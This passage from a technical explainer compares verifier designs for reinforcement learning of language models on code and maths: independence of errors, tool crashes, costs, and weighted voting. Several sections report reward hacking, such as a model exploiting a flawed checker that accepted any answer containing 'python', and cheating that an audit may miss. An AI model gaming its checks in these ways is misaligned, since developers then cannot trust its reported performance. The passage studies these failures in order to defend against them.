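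The rewards for testing contributed to this. With eight turns and a reward only for the final program, the success rate on LiveCodeBench was 36.1 percent, and revision broke 1.3 percent of the correct programs. With all three kinds of reward, the rate was 37.7 percent, and revision broke no correct programs. Jin and colleagues also list a system with a separate critic model at 33.4 percent, but it used a different base model and older problems, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

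ReVeal trains one model to write both programs and tests, but it still keeps grading separate from the model. The dataset's tests and the known correct program determine every reward. Before showing the model any test results during training, the system also discards tests that the correct program fails. An easy test that catches no bugs earns the same reward as a demanding one, so the incentive to look for bugs comes only from the rewards for the next program and the final one.

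### Do separate verifiers make separate mistakes?

The argument for separation has three premises. A separate verifier makes different mistakes from the generator, so it catches more of the generator's errors. The generator can't manipulate a verdict it doesn't control. A separate verdict also makes it easier to tell what went wrong.

A verifier accepts more wrong answers when it shares the generator's misconceptions. Suppose a generator gets 30 of 100 answers wrong. A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in ten, regardless of the mistake, accepts 3 of them. If it instead shares the misconception behind 10 of the wrong answers, and accepts all 10 along with one in ten of the other 20, it accepts 12.

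Using a different model as the verifier doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent of the generator's. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka cite earlier research in which generators and verifiers failed in related ways. CoSineVerifier and the model it helped train both started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. AgentV-RL's verifier and the generator it judged were different Qwen models. None of these experiments measured how often the verifier and generator made the same mistake.

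CoSineVerifier's reference answer and interpreter probably make it more independent of the generator than its separate weights do. A model that relies on a false mathematical identity when generating an answer may accept it again when judging, but a sandbox that evaluates the answer will return a number that doesn't match the reference. AgentV-RL has no reference answer, so it depends more on the judge's own mathematical reasoning.

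A verifier that runs code also makes tool errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues counted what happened to their verifier's Python calls:

| | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of calls | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| Median number of calls | 1 | 0 |
| Calls that returned a result | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Calls that ended in a Python error | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Calls over the limit of three | 2.1% | 2.0% |

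About one call in ten crashed, but the rate was almost the same for correct and wrong verdicts, so crashes explain few of the wrong ones. At least half of the wrong verdicts involved no code. The table counts a program that runs but calculates the wrong thing as a success, so it doesn't show the more dangerous tool errors.

When the verifier's own code fails, the training system should treat the result as a missing verdict, not a 0, and try again or use another checker. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* is stricter about timeouts and counts a proof in the language Dafny as a failure if it takes longer than 30 seconds, which can be unfair if the machine was busy.

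### Can the generator still influence the verdict?

Isolating the verifier protects well against direct tampering, such as editing the tests or forging a result, but not against an answer that exploits a flaw in the check itself. The checker that accepted any response containing "python" was a separate program, and it still led a model to abandon correct answers.

A judge that reads the generator's reasoning can go wrong in more ways than one that sees only a number. Zhang and colleagues added the backward check because, they say, a plausible but incorrect solution can mislead a judge that reads it in a single pass. Persuasive reasoning has less effect on scores from fixed rules, but a generator can learn to produce whatever features those rules count.

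The program verifier is harder to manipulate because it applies a mathematical standard and the audit prevents changes to the question. During training, the audit's rejections fell almost to zero, and to 0.4 percent of submissions on a set of tasks based on real software projects. But the audit detects only the cheating it can recognise, so a low rejection rate doesn't rule out cheating that it misses.

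A proof may be correct but apply to the wrong program. In those project tasks, the verified program is a simplified model of the behaviour that a repair needs, and the repair is separate code. When *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* required both, 88.1 percent of the simplified programs passed verification after training, but only 72.5 percent of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests.

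### When the generator outgrows the verifier

A fixed verifier may become less accurate as the generator learns to write longer or more unusual answers. None of these experiments tests this by training a generator far beyond its verifier. The nearest evidence comes from AutoPyVerifier. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka developed its checks on answers from GPT-4.1, then applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

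The results varied widely. For checks that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for an instruction-following benchmark, F1 fell only from 81.5 to 79.5. For GPT-5.4's checks on a benchmark of complicated function calls, it fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than for its first, unrefined set. A check's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on how one generator writes. The second generator was no stronger than the first, so these results show the effect of a change in style more than of a gain in ability.

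Retraining the verifier as the generator improves would address the problem, and ReVeal does this automatically because one model both generates and verifies. However, a verifier that keeps changing is harder to audit, and its scores from different weeks may not be comparable. A program verifier needs less updating, since a valid proof remains valid whoever wrote it. With such a verifier, training runs out of unsolved tasks before the verifier becomes outdated. For example, the trained model verified every unseen program in the tasks based on software projects.

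### What the extra checking costs

AgentV-RL's two checkers generated an average of 8,349 tokens per solution, compared with 2,560 for the same model judging in one pass, and took 323 seconds instead of 119. The forward and backward checks don't depend on each other, so running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Using only one of them roughly halves the computation.

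A separate verifier need not be slow. CoSineVerifier uses 95 tokens per verdict, while untrained Qwen models that reason at length before judging use 800 to 1,900. When a model was trained to write provably correct programs, each training step took about an hour, and the verifier ran while the model was still generating other rollouts. Updating the model took more than half of that hour, and a shorter time limit for the verifier would not have made the step faster.

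### A correct method and a crash

A single case is the easiest way to assess the third premise, that separation makes diagnosis clearer. In the example from the first section, the answer was √(324² + 432²), or 540. Suppose the model derives this expression correctly and writes that 324² + 432² = 291600. It then writes code to take the square root, but the code crashes because an import is missing. With no tool calls left, the model submits "√(324² + 432²)" as its answer. Of the other seven rollouts in the group, three answer 540 and four are wrong.

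| Design | Reward for this rollout | Effect on the crashed code |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated checker that only compares text | 0 | Penalised, along with the sound derivation |
| CoSineVerifier | 1, if it evaluates the expression correctly | Reinforced, along with the derivation |
| AgentV-RL, if someone used it for training | 1, if it accepts the derivation | Reinforced, along with the derivation |
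| Plug-and-play verifier | w × outcome, plus up to 1 − w for the true equation | The mathematics rules don't examine it |

With the text comparison, the rollout's advantage is −0.77, as in the earlier case of the missing print statement. Isolation makes no difference because there was no tampering. CoSineVerifier can recompute the expression and raise the advantage to +1. This rightly rewards the reasoning, but the update also makes the crashing code more likely. Training gives the model an incentive to fix its code only if such crashes make it miss answers in other rollouts, and a verifier that finishes the calculation weakens that incentive.

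The other two designs grade the program itself, so their verifiers can't work around a crash. A program that does not compile gets an obligation ratio of 0 from the program verifier. ReVeal handles the crash over several turns. Suppose the first program crashes, the model writes tests that are all correct, and its second program passes everything. Before the training algorithm subtracts the expected reward, the three turns earn:

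| Turn | Reward for the final program | Reward for the turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that crashes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct tests | 6 | 1, plus 1 for the next program | 8 |
| Program that passes | 6 | 1 | 7 |

If the first program had passed, it would have earned 7 instead of 6. ReVeal therefore rewards the repair but still gives the model a reason to avoid the crash.

The program verifier's environment can complete the agent's work in one way. A second model, trained to write proofs and then frozen, rewrites the annotations in each submission but leaves the program unchanged. The environment scores both versions and keeps the higher score. If the agent's own proof scores 0.67 and the rewritten one verifies, the agent gets 3, so its faulty annotations are rewarded too.

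In 165 of 1,589 test episodes, the rewritten version succeeded where the agent's own had failed. With this help, 93.5 percent of the DafnyBench programs verified, compared with 88.7 percent in a run without it, so the higher figure measures the two models together. The agent sees the corrected proof and can learn from it within the episode, which is not possible with the crashed code in the table.

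A separate verifier therefore improves diagnosis only if the developer keeps more than its verdict. If the log shows that the generator's code crashed, but the verifier gets the right answer by following the generator's written method, the failure was a tool error. This check is close to the repair test described earlier. If the system stores only the verdict of 1, the developer won't see the crash and will overestimate how well the model writes code.

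### An unreliable verifier as a vote

Some training systems have no reference answers and treat the most common answer in a group as correct. A tool-using verifier can influence this vote as a hard filter, which removes every rollout the verifier doesn't accept, or as a soft weight, which keeps every rollout but counts the accepted ones more. When the verifier has low precision, meaning that many of the answers it accepts are wrong, weighting can improve the vote in cases where filtering makes it worse.

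Suppose a verifier examines 16 rollouts on each of two tasks:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 rollouts, 3 accepted | 5 rollouts, 1 accepted |
| Most common wrong answer | 5 rollouts, 1 accepted | 3 rollouts, 2 accepted |
| Other answers, all different | 7 rollouts, 2 accepted | 8 rollouts, 3 accepted |

Only 4 of the 12 accepted rollouts are correct, a precision of one third. The verdicts still carry some information, because the verifier accepts 44 percent of correct rollouts and 35 percent of wrong ones, so J is slightly above zero. The votes for the correct answer and the most common wrong one are:

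| Method | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 4 to 5, wrong | 5 to 3, right |
| Hard filter | 3 to 1, right | 1 to 2, wrong |
| Accepted rollouts count double | 7 to 6, right | 6 to 5, right |

The filter corrects the result for task A but makes task B wrong by discarding four of its five correct rollouts. Counting accepted rollouts twice corrects task A, where the vote was close, and preserves the clear correct majority in task B. The weight has to match the quality of the verifier. If accepted rollouts counted four times, the correct answer to task B would again lose, by 8 votes to 9.

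This choice matters most when the verifier's own code often crashes. A filter discards any rollout whose check crashes, while a weighted vote still counts that rollout as one vote. AgentV-RL uses its verdicts in both ways. It ranks solutions by average confidence, so one low score can't eliminate a solution, but it revises a solution if even one checker objects. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 40.0 percent after the first round of revision and fell to 33.3 percent after the second, which spoiled two correct solutions and repaired none.
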